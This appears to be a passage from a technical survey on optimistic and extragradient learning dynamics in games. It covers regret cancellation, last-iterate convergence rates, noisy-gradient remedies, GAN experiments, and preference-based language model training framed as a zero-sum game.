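Optimistic mirror descent (OMD) is the general algorithm, and OG is its Euclidean case. OMD uses the same divergence as mirror-prox, the Bregman divergence D(u, z) of ω, which is the height of ω(u) above the tangent to ω at z. It is never negative and is zero only when u = z, but it is not a true distance because swapping u and z generally changes its value. For example, with ω(u) = Σ uᵢ ln uᵢ, the divergence from a fair coin to the strategy (0.9, 0.1) is 0.368, and in the other direction it is 0.511.

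In *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013), OMD keeps a second sequence g_t next to the strategies z_t that the players use. Round t has two lines:

play the z_t that minimises η⟨M_t, u⟩ + D(u, g_{t−1}) over allowed u,

then set g_t to the u that minimises η⟨F(z_t), u⟩ + D(u, g_{t−1}).

Optimistic mirror descent with the guess M_t = F(g_{t−1}) is mirror-prox, which needs an extra gradient evaluation at each step to compute the guess. Setting M_t = F(z_{t−1}) avoids this by reusing the gradient from the previous step.

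When ω(u) = ½‖u‖², the two updates without constraints are z_t = g_{t−1} − ηF(z_{t−1}) and g_t = g_{t−1} − ηF(z_t), which is Popov's method and therefore OG. With constraints, both updates end in a projection. A projection can send many points to the same point, so we can no longer recover g_{t−1} from z_t and reduce the two updates to one.

With the entropy function on the simplex this reduction still works. Let ℓ_t be the x player's loss vector Ay_t, which lists what each of its actions would have cost in round t. The first line makes x_t(i) proportional to g_{t−1}(i)·exp(−ηℓ_{t−1}(i)), and the second makes g_t(i) proportional to g_{t−1}(i)·exp(−ηℓ_t(i)). Eliminating g gives optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU):

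x_{t+1}(i) is proportional to x_t(i)·exp(−2ηℓ_t(i) + ηℓ_{t−1}(i)).

The y player does the same with the signs reversed, since it maximises. The cumulative score is the same as in ordinary multiplicative weights, except that the latest loss counts twice.

Here is one such step in matching pennies, with η = 0.1. Both players start by showing heads with probability 0.75. The first update is an ordinary one because there is no earlier loss, and it moves these probabilities to 0.7308 and 0.7683. The first player's expected loss from heads is now 2 × 0.7683 − 1 = 0.5366, up from 0.5 in the round before, and the expected loss from tails is −0.5366. The optimistic estimate for heads is 2 × 0.5366 − 0.5 = 0.5731. The player multiplies 0.7308 by exp(−0.0573) and 0.2692 by exp(0.0573) and rescales, which gives heads a probability of 0.7076. The second player's probability of heads rises to 0.7830.

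This step reduces the summed Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the strategies from 0.2896 to 0.2877. An ordinary multiplicative-weights step from the same position would have raised it to 0.2915. Daskalakis and Panageas proved that OMWU, starting from uniform strategies, converges to the equilibrium if the equilibrium is unique and η is small enough.

### Why the regrets cancel

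The regret of OMD has a bound with a useful negative term. Take the x player, with M_t = ℓ_{t−1}, and compare its play with any fixed strategy u. The loss difference in round t splits into three parts:

⟨ℓ_t, x_t − u⟩ = ⟨ℓ_t, g_t − u⟩ + ⟨ℓ_{t−1}, x_t − g_t⟩ + ⟨ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}, x_t − g_t⟩.

Because g_t and x_t are minimisers, η times the first part is at most D(u, g_{t−1}) − D(u, g_t) − D(g_t, g_{t−1}), and η times the second is at most D(g_t, g_{t−1}) − D(g_t, x_t) − D(x_t, g_{t−1}). The terms D(g_t, g_{t−1}) cancel. Over all rounds the terms in u add up to at most R, the largest divergence from the starting point to any strategy. The third part is the cost of the prediction error, and the remaining negative divergences absorb some of it. What is left of them penalises movement. With the constants of Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*,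 the result is

regret ≤ R/η + η Σ‖ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}‖² − (1/8η) Σ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖².

For OMWU, the norm of a loss vector is its largest entry in absolute value, and the norm of a change in strategy is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The middle term of the regret bound for ordinary mirror descent is Σ‖ℓ_t‖², which keeps growing even when the opponent's strategy stays the same.

In a matrix game with payments between −1 and 1, the x player's losses change by at most as much as y moves, and the other way round. So one player's positive term is at most η times the sum of the other's squared movements, while the other's own bound subtracts 1/(8η) times the same sum. Adding the two bounds gives

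R_x + R_y ≤ 2R/η − (1/(8η) − η) Σ(‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖² + ‖y_t − y_{t−1}‖²).

If η ≤ 1/√8, the last term cannot be positive, and the total regret stays below 2R/η for any number of rounds. The duality gap of the players' average strategies therefore falls like 1/T. If each player has 1,000 actions and starts from the uniform strategy, R = ln 1000 and the gap after T rounds is at most about 39/T. The bound for mirror-prox was about 20/T after T steps, but each step uses two gradients, so the two guarantees are about the same per gradient.

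Syrgkanis and colleagues drop the negative term at this point. Keeping it gives a statement about the path itself. In a zero-sum matrix game the total regret is T times the gap of the averages, so it cannot be negative, and for η < 1/√8

Σ(‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖² + ‖y_t − y_{t−1}‖²) ≤ 16R/(1 − 8η²).

In the example with 1,000 actions and η = 1/4, the right-hand side is about 221, so the sum of squares for a single round can exceed 0.01 in at most about 22,000 rounds, however long play continues. This rules out the steady circling of ordinary regularised learning, but it doesn't prove convergence. Steps of length 1/t have a finite sum of squares but an infinite total length, so in principle the strategies could keep drifting ever more slowly. Daskalakis and Panageas needed a different argument for OMWU. They showed that the divergence to the equilibrium falls until play is close to it, and that the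 update is a contraction from there.

The cancellation requires both players to be optimistic. If only the x player is optimistic on xy and the y player takes plain gradient steps, the squared distance to the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1 + η⁴ per step. The iterates therefore don't converge, although at η = 0.1 they trace almost a perfect circle, and the distance grows by only about 5% over 1,000 steps.

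The argument extends to more players if they take smaller steps, and each player may use a different algorithm as long as its regret has a bound of this form. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) relies on the same negative movement terms, with step sizes that change during play.

### Optimism is not momentum

OG resembles gradient descent with momentum, since both remember something about the previous step. The usual momentum update is

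z_{k+1} = z_k − ηF(z_k) + β(z_k − z_{k−1}),

with β positive, often 0.9. Unrolled, it moves the players by −η times F(z_k) + βF(z_{k−1}) + β²F(z_{k−2}) + …, so old gradients keep pushing in their old direction. In OG the previous gradient enters with the opposite sign. On a rotating path momentum carries the players further outwards, whereas OG corrects for the turn.

OG behaves differently from momentum with a negative β, although Daskalakis and Panageas remark in a footnote that the two are equivalent. In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) prove that simultaneous updates fail to converge on games of the form x·Ay, whether β is positive, zero or negative. Negative momentum converges on these games only if the players take turns updating.

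On xy, a step moves away from the equilibrium if it uses the gradient at its starting point, stays at the same distance if it uses the gradient at its midpoint, and moves closer if it uses the gradient at its end point. OG extrapolates the gradient one full step ahead. Negative momentum, once its weights are rescaled to sum to one, extrapolates by |β|/(1 + |β|) of a step. This is less than half a step for every |β| < 1, so the iterates still move away from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1 and β = −0.5, the squared distance grows by about 0.15% per step.

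Negative momentum helps when the players' own objectives are curved, but *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, 2020) finds that its local convergence rate is suboptimal even then. Daskalakis and colleagues tried ordinary momentum, in Nesterov's form, on the problem of learning a mean, and the cycle narrowed but did not disappear.

### Why OG suits independent players

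In OG each player plays its current strategy, observes its own gradient there, and combines it with the gradient it stored a round earlier. This requires no trial rounds, unlike EG, where the two players have to agree on which rounds are trials and an opponent who knows the schedule can exploit it. Both OG players follow the same rule, and neither needs to know the payoff matrix or how many actions the other has. Rakhlin and Sridharan designed their 2013 algorithm for these conditions, and note that mirror-prox doesn't meet them.

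An opponent who alternates between y = 1 and y = 0 makes EG's regret grow linearly but causes OG little regret. Every round with y = 1 moves the OG player's g by −η, and no later round undoes this. With η = 0.1, the player reaches −1, the lowest strategy allowed, after ten such rounds. By then its regret against always playing −1 is 5.5, and it does not grow afterwards.

A harder opponent alternates between y = 1 and y = −1, so each gradient has the opposite sign from the last. The OG player then loses about 1.5η per round, three times as much as plain gradient descent would, while any fixed strategy breaks even. A constant step size therefore doesn't guarantee low regret against every opponent. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* notes that with steps that shrink like 1/√t, OG's regret is at most of order √T against any opponent, provided the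 gradients and strategies stay bounded. Two OG players facing each other can keep η constant.

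## How fast the last iterate converges with exact gradients

EG and OG converge to a saddle point in every convex-concave game, but the descent inequality gives a rate only for the best iterate. The last iterate's rate depends on the error measure and on whether the same bound must hold for all games or may depend on the game.

Let D be the distance from the starting point to a solution. Without constraints, one can measure the error by the length of F(z), written ‖F(z)‖, or by the duality gap against strategies within distance D of the solution. The gap is at most a constant times D‖F(z)‖, so a bound on ‖F‖ also bounds the gap. Many papers report the squared length, which makes the rate look faster. For example, the O(1/K) rate in the title of Gorbunov and colleagues' paper is for ‖F‖², which implies an O(1/√K) bound on the duality gap.

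### A lower bound of 1/√T

Suppose f = νxy, where ν is a constant between 0 and L. Each EG step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η²ν² + η⁴ν⁴, and at distance d the gap is at least νDd. The distance shrinks quickly if ν is large, and if ν is tiny the gap is small from the start, though the players hardly move. The worst ν for a run of T steps is in between, at about 1/(η√T). The distance then falls only to about 61% of its initial value, and the gap is still at least 0.61D²/(η√T).

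For example, with L = 1, η = 1/2 and T = 10,000, the bad value is ν = 0.02 and the final gap is at least 0.012D². The average trial point does much better on the same run, with a gap below 0.0005D². Adding up the EG steps gives z_T − z₀ = −ηΣF(z̃_t). Because F is linear here, its value at the average trial point has length ‖z_T − z₀‖/(ηT), whatever ν is.

Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for any method that applies the same rule at every step and, when F is linear, builds its step from at most k successive applications of F (k = 2 for EG). For every T there is a game of the form x·My, plus linear terms, in which the gap after T steps is at least LD²/(k√(20T)). They also show that shrinking EG's step size over time doesn't make it converge faster than 1/√T. Averages can converge faster because the bound assumes the same rule at every step, while the weight of each new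 point in a running average changes from step to step.

OG uses two past gradients, so this theorem does not cover it, but *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* proves a lower bound of the same order for OG.

In both results the hard game depends on T. For a fixed game f = x·My, with M square and invertible, OG's error eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by M's singular values. The 1/√T bound therefore limits guarantees made without knowing the game.

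### Why the length of F never rises

Matching the lower bound requires showing that the last iterate is not much worse than the best. Golowich and colleagues did this first, but they had to assume that the derivative of F is also Lipschitz, and they conjectured that this assumption was necessary. Gorbunov and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that ‖F‖ never increases along a run of EG if F is monotone and L-Lipschitz and η is at most 1/(√2L). Cai and colleagues then found a short proof for every η below 1/L.

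Their proof uses two inequalities. Monotonicity, applied to z and z⁺, says that the inner product of F(z⁺) − F(z) with z⁺ − z is non-negative. Since z⁺ − z = −ηF(z̃), this gives

⟨F(z⁺) − F(z), F(z̃)⟩ ≤ 0.

The points z̃ and z⁺ differ by η(F(z̃) − F(z)), so for η < 1/L the Lipschitz property gives

‖F(z⁺) − F(z̃)‖² ≤ ‖F(z) − F(z̃)‖².

Expand both squares, cancel ‖F(z̃)‖² and rearrange:

‖F(z⁺)‖² ≤ ‖F(z)‖² + 2⟨F(z⁺) − F(z), F(z̃)⟩ ≤ ‖F(z)‖².

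The last iterate is therefore also the best one so far, as measured by ‖F‖. The trial steps have length η‖F(z_t)‖, and their squares add up to at most D²/(1 − η²L²), so

‖F(z_T)‖ ≤ D/(η√(1 − η²L²)·√T).

Gorbunov and colleagues bound the gap by about 4.6LD²/√T at η = 1/(2L). For the game νxy, the gap is at least 1.2LD²/√T at the same step size, so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of about four.

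Gorbunov and colleagues found their inequality with a computer's help. They wrote the problem of finding the largest possible one-step increase in ‖F‖² as a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. The maximum increase was zero, and the solver's multipliers helped them choose which inequalities to add and with what weights.

The proof needs more than the Minty condition, which only compares points with a solution, because it applies monotonicity to two successive iterates. The trial and real steps also need to be the same size. Gorbunov and colleagues obtain a rate under the Minty condition by making the real step at most half as long as the trial step, but with such steps they found cases numerically in which ‖F‖ increases.

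The same facts give a slightly stronger result for any single game. The values ‖F(z_t)‖² never increase and have a finite sum, so T‖F(z_T)‖² tends to zero and the error eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√T. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* credits Antonakopoulos (2024) with proving this o(1/√T) rate for the gap under constraints. This is consistent with the lower bound because a small enough ν delays the improvement past any given T.

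### The tangent residual

With constraints, ‖F‖ is no longer a useful measure of error, because it need not be zero at a solution. A common replacement is the natural residual, the distance from z to P(z − F(z)), which is zero exactly at the solutions. But Cai and colleagues found small games in which the natural residual rises from one step of EG to the next, and the gap can rise too.

They used the tangent residual instead, which measures only the part of the players' desired movement that the boundary doesn't block. At a point z of the allowed set, the normal cone contains the vectors that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every allowed move. Let c(z) be the projection of −F(z) onto this cone. Then the tangent residual is

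r(z) = ‖F(z) + c(z)‖.

In the interior, c(z) = 0 and r(z) = ‖F(z)‖. For a player who minimises x on [0, 1], the descent direction at the solution x = 0 points out of the interval, so r(0) = 0.

Suppose both players in matching pennies always show heads. F then has length 2. The first player is losing and can gain by shifting probability from heads to tails. The second player would gain from more probability on heads but already has all of it there. Only the first player's half of F counts toward r, so r = √2.

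In a matrix game, the gap equals the maximum of ⟨F(z), z − z′⟩ over all strategy pairs z′. This maximum is at most r(z) times the largest distance between two strategy pairs. That distance is 2, so the gap is at most 2r(z).

Cai and colleagues prove that r(z⁺) ≤ r(z) for every monotone, L-Lipschitz F, every closed convex set and every η < 1/L. The proof combines the two inequalities above with inequalities from the projections. For example, z̃ is the projection of z − ηF(z), so the vector from z̃ to z − ηF(z) lies in the normal cone at z̃, and its inner product with z⁺ − z̃ is at most zero. Adding all the inequalities with suitable weights shows that η²(r(z)² − r(z⁺)²) is at least a sum of two squared lengths, so it is non-negative. Both squared lengths are zero when there are no constraints. Their original proof, found by a computer search, used an identity between polynomials of degree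 8 in 27 variables.

The resulting bound is

r(z_T) ≤ 3D/(η√(1 − η²L²)·√T),

and the gap has the same 1/√T rate. For OG the tangent residual alone may rise. Cai and colleagues therefore add a correction to its square, the squared difference between F at z and at the latest trial point. They prove that the sum never increases if η < 1/(2L), which gives OG the 1/√T rate as well. Before their work, neither method had a rate for its last iterate that held for all matrix games on the simplex.

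These results assume a constant step size and a known L. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms* removes the need to know L with a version of EG that estimates it during the run and lets the step size grow again after a bad start. Its last iterate has the o(1/√T) rate in a measure that bounds the tangent residual from above. A version with backtracking, which retries a step with a smaller η when the first attempt fails a test, has the same rate when F is only locally Lipschitz and needs only finitely many retries.

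### Linear rates in matrix games

An algorithm converges at a linear rate if its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, by Wei and colleagues (2021), proved such a rate for OG in games f = x·Ay on polytopes, which include all matrix games on the simplex. Behind linear rates of this kind is a geometric condition, namely that far from the solutions the players must have a strong incentive to move. More exactly, there is a constant c > 0 with

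r(z) ≥ c·dist(z) for every allowed z,

where dist(z) is the distance from z to the nearest solution.

Matrix games satisfy this condition because their gap is piecewise linear. The gap is the payment when the second player plays a best pure response to x, minus the payment when the first player plays a best pure response to y, so it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. On a polytope, such a function grows at least in proportion to the distance from its minimisers. Since r is at least half the gap, so does r.

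For EG, the linear rate now takes a few lines. Cai and colleagues show that r(z⁺) is at most (1 + ηL + η²L²)/η times the length of the trial step, so a short trial step means that z⁺ is already close to a solution. Put this into the descent inequality, with z* as the solution nearest to z:

dist(z⁺)² ≤ dist(z)²/(1 + κ), where κ = (1 − η²L²)·(ηc)²/(1 + ηL + η²L²)².

At η = 1/(2L), κ is about 0.06(c/L)².

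The weakness of this bound is that c can be arbitrarily small, even in a game with two actions per player and payments between 0 and 1. Consider the game in which the first player pays the second according to

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

for a small positive δ. The only equilibrium has the first player choose row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the second choose column 1 with probability 1/(2 + 2δ), which is nearly one half. Suppose the first player always chooses row 1 and the second always column 2. The first player wants to stay there. The second would gain only δ by switching to column 1, so r = δ/√2, although the distance to the equilibrium is about 0.7. Thus c is at most about δ.

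For δ = 0.01, the formula for κ guarantees only that the distance halves about every 290,000 steps. With more actions, c can be much smaller still. Cai and colleagues point out that the linear rate of Wei and colleagues may not beat 1/√T until the number of steps is exponential in the dimension.

### OMWU and the cost of remembering

Daskalakis and Panageas proved that OMWU converges when the equilibrium is unique, but their proof gives no rate. Under the same assumption, Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate with a constant that depends on the game. OMWU has no uniform 1/√T rate like those of EG and OG, because its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, credit this result to the 2024 paper *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*.

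The game with δ illustrates the problem. Suppose δ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and both players start from uniform strategies. Column 2 is better at first, so the second player's probability of column 1 falls to about 0.08. Row 1 then becomes better for the first player, who shifts almost all probability to it. Within a few hundred rounds the gap is about 0.01, and the players seem to have nearly converged.

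But the second player now gains δ per round by moving back towards column 1, so its probability of column 1 slowly rises, taking about 2,500 rounds to reach one half. During this time row 1 remains better for the first player, whose probability of row 2 falls to about 10⁻³⁰. Once the probability of column 1 exceeds one half, the first player should start using row 2. However, OMWU bases its strategy on cumulative scores, and row 1's large lead takes thousands of rounds to undo. Meanwhile, the second player keeps moving towards column 1. After about 5,000 rounds, its probability of column 1 is about 0.92, and the gap is back up to about 0.42.

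Reducing δ to 0.001 delays this peak by a factor of about ten but does not lower it. So no bound that depends only on T and the number of actions can go to zero as T grows. The best iterate is much better here, since the gap falls to about 0.005 before it rises.

In the same game, projected OG also moves the first player to row 1, but the projection discards any further push in that direction. When the probability of column 1 passes its equilibrium value, after about 1,000 rounds, the first player immediately starts to put probability on row 2. The equilibrium probability of row 2 is only about 0.01, so the first player's strategy needs to change only slightly, and the gap stays below 0.02. OG is "forgetful" in that it keeps only a strategy and the latest gradient from round to round, rather than the whole history of scores.

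### Harmonic games

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, October 2026) removes the assumption of a unique equilibrium for many games. Harmonic games can have any number of players, and their incentives to deviate balance out. This means each action can be given a positive weight such that, at every combination of pure actions, the weighted gains and losses from all unilateral switches, summed over all players, add up to zero. In matching pennies, for example, if both players show heads, the first would gain 2 by switching and the second would lose 2. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, but some harmonic games aren't zero-sum and have a non-monotone F.

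A game is harmonic if, once each player's part of F is multiplied by a positive constant, the Minty condition holds with equality at some interior point. Continuous-time regularised learning therefore conserves a weighted divergence from that point, as it conserves an unweighted one in zero-sum games. An ordinary discrete step increases this divergence, and an implicit step decreases it. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that when η is small, the optimistic step is close enough to the implicit one to decrease the divergence too.

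The theorem bounds the divergence from the current strategies to their limit by a constant times exp(−γη²t), where γ depends on the game and the starting point. The result covers OMWU, its extragradient counterpart and versions with several other penalties in place of the entropy. It requires a non-degeneracy condition that always holds when F is linear. If there are several equilibria, the limit is the point with the smallest weighted divergence from the starting strategies among those where the Minty equality holds.

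The game with δ has an interior equilibrium, so it is harmonic and this theorem applies to it. The linear rate is compatible with the arbitrarily slow convergence because γ can be tiny. In each step, the divergence falls by roughly η² times the squared length of F, measured in a geometry that gives almost no weight to actions with almost no probability. OMWU therefore makes almost no progress while the probability of row 2 is near 10⁻³⁰.

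According to the same paper, Orabona proved in 2026 that OMWU with a small constant step size converges in convex-concave problems more generally, but without a rate.

### Anchoring

The lower bound of 1/√T applies to methods that repeat the same rule. One way around it is to pull the players back towards their starting point z₀ with a force that fades over time. Anchored EG does this in both steps:

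z̃ = z + β(z₀ − z) − ηF(z),

z⁺ = z + β(z₀ − z) − ηF(z̃),

with β = 1/(t + 2) at step t. Gorbunov and colleagues credit Yoon and Ryu (2021) with proving that ‖F‖² then falls like 1/T² at the last iterate, and that no method using only gradients can improve on this order for all monotone, Lipschitz F. In terms of ‖F‖ or the gap, the rate is 1/T, the same as for the average of plain EG.

Continuous time shows why a pull towards the wrong place can help. The anchored flow is dz/dt = −F(z) + (z₀ − z)/t. Multiply by t and, for a linear F(z) = Kz, write s = tz. This gives ds/dt = z₀ − Ks, and its solution is

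z(t) = (1/t) × the integral of exp(−Ku)z₀ from u = 0 to t.

The plain gradient flow, which has no anchor, is at exp(−Ku)z₀ at time u. In a game of the form x·My, this flow circles, and the anchored flow equals its running average. The players' current strategies are therefore this average, and ‖F‖ is at most 2D/t for every M.

Versions of OG with anchoring also reach the 1/T rate, and according to Cai, Luo and colleagues they do so with independent players. In matrix games, however, the error bounds for these versions grow polynomially with the number of actions.

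OG also converges faster if the players take turns instead of updating simultaneously, though only by a constant factor. On xy, taking turns lets OG converge for step sizes up to 2/3 instead of 1/√3, and for small η it roughly halves the number of steps. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) finds the same two effects for a family of algorithms that choose actions in proportion to their accumulated regret.

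### Turning averages into last iterates

Cai, Luo and colleagues get rid of the polynomial dependence by making the players use their averages directly. Each player privately runs a learning algorithm that produces strategies x̂₁, x̂₂, … for the first player and ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … for the second. In round t they play the averages

x_t = (x̂₁ + … + x̂_t)/t and y_t = (ŷ₁ + … + ŷ_t)/t.

The difficulty is that the first player's algorithm needs the losses Aŷ_t, while the player observes ℓ_t = Ay_t. Because the losses are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover the missing vector by subtraction:

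Aŷ_t = tℓ_t − (t − 1)ℓ_{t−1}.

If both players do this, their private algorithms behave as if the players were using x̂_t and ŷ_t against each other, although they never play these strategies. Neither player needs to see the other's strategy or know the payoff matrix.

When the private algorithm is OMWU, the known bound on its averages applies to the strategies actually played. The earlier bound of about 39/T for 1,000 actions per player therefore holds for the gap in round T itself, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of actions.

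The guarantee holds in every round, and the players don't have to choose T in advance. A guarantee only for a preset round T would be trivial to meet, because the players could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play their average strategies once. The guarantee also limits the total amount by which each player falls short of the best response in each round. The bounds 39/t add up to about 400 over 10,000 rounds, whereas against an arbitrary opponent this total can grow linearly.

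The method can also turn an error of size ε in each observed loss into an error of (2t − 1)ε, because recovering Aŷ_t multiplies the latest observation by t. This is one reason players who see only their own payoffs need a modified algorithm with a much slower rate. An opponent who does not follow the scheme can also make the recovered losses grow with t, so the usual regret bound no longer applies.

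The subtraction also requires each player's payoff to be linear in its own strategy and in the joint strategy of its opponents. Matrix games satisfy this, as do games in which many players face each other in pairs. Games between neural networks generally don't, because the payoffs are not linear in the weights. In stochastic games, the value of a policy is generally not linear in the opponent's policy, because the opponent's actions also affect which states the players visit.

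## What experiments show: neural networks, noisy gradients and game solvers

The guarantees so far assume exact gradients, and most also assume a convex-concave game. Neural network training meets neither condition, so only experiments can show whether a look-ahead step helps there. Few of these experiments measure the duality gap. Most report how good the generated samples look or how often one model beats another, which is weaker evidence of convergence to equilibrium.

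### Generative adversarial networks

In a GAN, the generator is the network that produces samples, and the discriminator is its opponent. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator's samples have the same distribution as the real data.

Daskalakis and colleagues tested OG by training GANs on DNA sequences drawn from a known distribution, which let them measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generator's output and the true distribution. They drew 40,000 sequences of six letters and held out a tenth for validation. The baselines were gradient descent, two forms of momentum, and Adagrad, which adapts the step size. They trained 50 models for each combination of method and learning rate.

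The model to evaluate was chosen in two ways, which correspond roughly to the best and the last iterate. When it was the model with the lowest discriminator loss on the held-out data, OG had a lower divergence than the gradient-descent variants. When it was the model from the last epoch, optimistic Adam, which adds OG's correction to the Adam optimiser, did best.

People training GANs often update the discriminator five times for each generator update, which makes the generator's next gradient harder to predict. In the experiment, OG did better with one update each, which is some evidence that its benefit depends on a predictable opponent.

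However, the divergence measures only the generator. When the players cycle in the xy game, x passes through its equilibrium value twice per lap, each time when y is farthest from its own. A good generator at one checkpoint therefore does not rule out cycling, though cycling is a less likely explanation for consistently good results over 50 runs.

The same paper used optimistic Adam to train a generator and discriminator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It evaluated the generated images by inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied they are. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator update per generator update scored higher than ordinary Adam with either one or five discriminator updates per generator update.

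It is doubtful that looking ahead explains this gain. Adam steps along a running average of the gradients g_t,

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t,

and rescales the step for each weight. Optimistic Adam uses 2m_t − m_{t−1} in place of m_t, with each term rescaled separately. The CIFAR-10 runs set β₁ = 0.5, and then 2m_t − m_{t−1} is exactly g_t. Apart from the rescaling, optimistic Adam was therefore taking plain gradient steps. Its advantage over Adam may come from removing momentum's outward push.

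Two other papers from 2018 used a true trial step. Gidel, Berard and colleagues combined extrapolation with Adam in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* and tested it on CIFAR-10. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* added an extragradient step to GAN training on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Both evaluations relied largely on sample quality, so they too don't show how close the two networks came to equilibrium.

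### How noise defeats extragradient

GAN training estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. Suppose every evaluation of F returns the true value plus an independent random error with mean zero and expected squared length σ². By the descent inequality, an EG step with exact gradients reduces the squared distance to the solution by at least

(1 − η²L²)·η²‖F(z)‖².

With noise, the real step also carries η times the error at the trial point, which adds η²σ² to the expected squared distance. The look-ahead reduces that distance by an amount that is also of order η². Once ‖F(z)‖ falls well below σ, the noise adds more than the look-ahead removes, and the descent argument fails. A smaller η doesn't help, because it shrinks both amounts by the same factor. In a game with enough curvature, the reduction is proportional to η, so smaller steps do help.

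Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, work this out for xy with noise only in the x player's gradient. If d² is the expected squared distance to the equilibrium, one EG step gives

new d² = (1 − η² + η⁴)d² + η²(1 + η²)σ².

For a constant η below 1, d² settles at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²). This is 1.02σ² at η = 0.1 and approaches σ², not zero, as η shrinks. Decreasing the step size over time doesn't help either, because the recursion raises any d² below σ² and keeps any d² above σ² from dropping below it. So d² never falls below the smaller of σ² and its starting value, whatever the step sizes. EG kept cycling in their simulation with η = 1/t^0.6.

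Zheng, Li and So (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that OG has the same problem. The averages still converge at the usual 1/√T rate. The last iterate of noisy EG can converge too if ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ is strictly positive away from the solutions, but on xy this inner product is always zero.

### Reducing the noise

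The most direct remedy is to average each gradient over a larger batch. With B independent samples, the variance falls from σ² to σ²/B, and the level at which d² settles on xy falls in proportion. Full convergence therefore requires batches that keep growing. Consistent with this, Daskalakis and colleagues found that when they trained a GAN to learn the mean of a normal distribution, OG stayed stable with noisy gradients if the batches were large enough. They show runs with batches of 50 and 200.

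Variance reduction is cheaper when the data set is finite. The players occasionally compute the full gradient at a snapshot s. In between they pick a random data point i and use

F_i(z) − F_i(s) + F(s),

where F_i is the contribution of that data point. This estimate is right on average, and its error vanishes as z and s approach the same solution. According to Hsieh and colleagues, Chavdarova and colleagues (2019) built a version of EG on this idea and proved a linear rate. But the proof requires F to be strongly monotone, meaning that the inner product of F(z) − F(w) with z − w is at least a positive constant times ‖z − w‖². The xy game doesn't satisfy this. Chavdarova and colleagues also found that EG with a constant step size can diverge geometrically if the variance of the noise is unbounded.

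### A long trial step and a short real step

Hsieh and colleagues keep the noise but use a trial step of size γ and a smaller real step of size η. The gain per step is of order γη‖F(z)‖², while the noise in the real step adds an error of only about η²σ². If F is not linear, noise in the trial step adds terms of order γ²ηLσ². For the players to be able to reach the solution from any starting point, the sum of γη over all steps must be infinite, while the sums of η² and γ²η must stay finite. These conditions can't all hold when γ = η, because the sum of η² would have to be both infinite and finite.

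On xy, with γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, each step removes about 1% of d², the same as EG with both steps at 0.1, but d² settles at about 0.013σ² instead of 1.02σ². Shrinking η over time brings d² down to zero. In simulations, γ = 1/t^0.1 with η = 1/t^0.9 converged.

They prove convergence with probability one whenever every solution satisfies the Minty condition, even if F is not monotone. For monotone games with linear F, the expected squared distance falls as 1/t. Without linearity, they prove a rate of 1/t^(1/3) if the length of F grows at least in proportion to the distance from the solutions.

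### A small perturbation

Zheng and colleagues add curvature instead. They run ordinary noisy EG or OG on

f(x, y) + (τ/2)‖x‖² − (τ/2)‖y‖²

for a small τ > 0. The new terms pull both players towards the origin, so the iterates converge better, but to the solution of a slightly different game.

A rough calculation shows how to choose τ. The distance to the perturbed game's equilibrium shrinks by a fraction of about ητ per step, so η must be about 1/(τT) for the effect of the starting point to fade within T steps. Noise then leaves a squared distance of about ησ²/τ from that equilibrium, or a distance of about σ/(τ√T). The perturbation adds an error of order τ. The two errors balance when τ is about T^(−1/4), which is also the order of the final gap.

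This T^(−1/4) rate is proven for the last iterate when T is known in advance. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many steps, compared with 4 times for the averages. The previous best rate under comparable assumptions was about T^(−1/7), where halving the gap takes 128 times as many steps. If T is not known in advance, τ has to shrink during the run, and the guarantee for constrained games weakens to T^(−1/5).

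These proofs are for convex-concave games. They show that noise is not a fundamental obstacle to last-iterate convergence, but they don't cover GANs.

### Language models as players

More recent experiments use these methods to train language models on human preferences. The usual approach to such training gives each response a score and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference in scores. This assumption rules out cyclic preferences, which can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

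*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats such preferences as a zero-sum game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other. The game is symmetric, so one model can learn by playing itself. As with GANs, the last iterate matters because playing the average policy would mean storing every past model.

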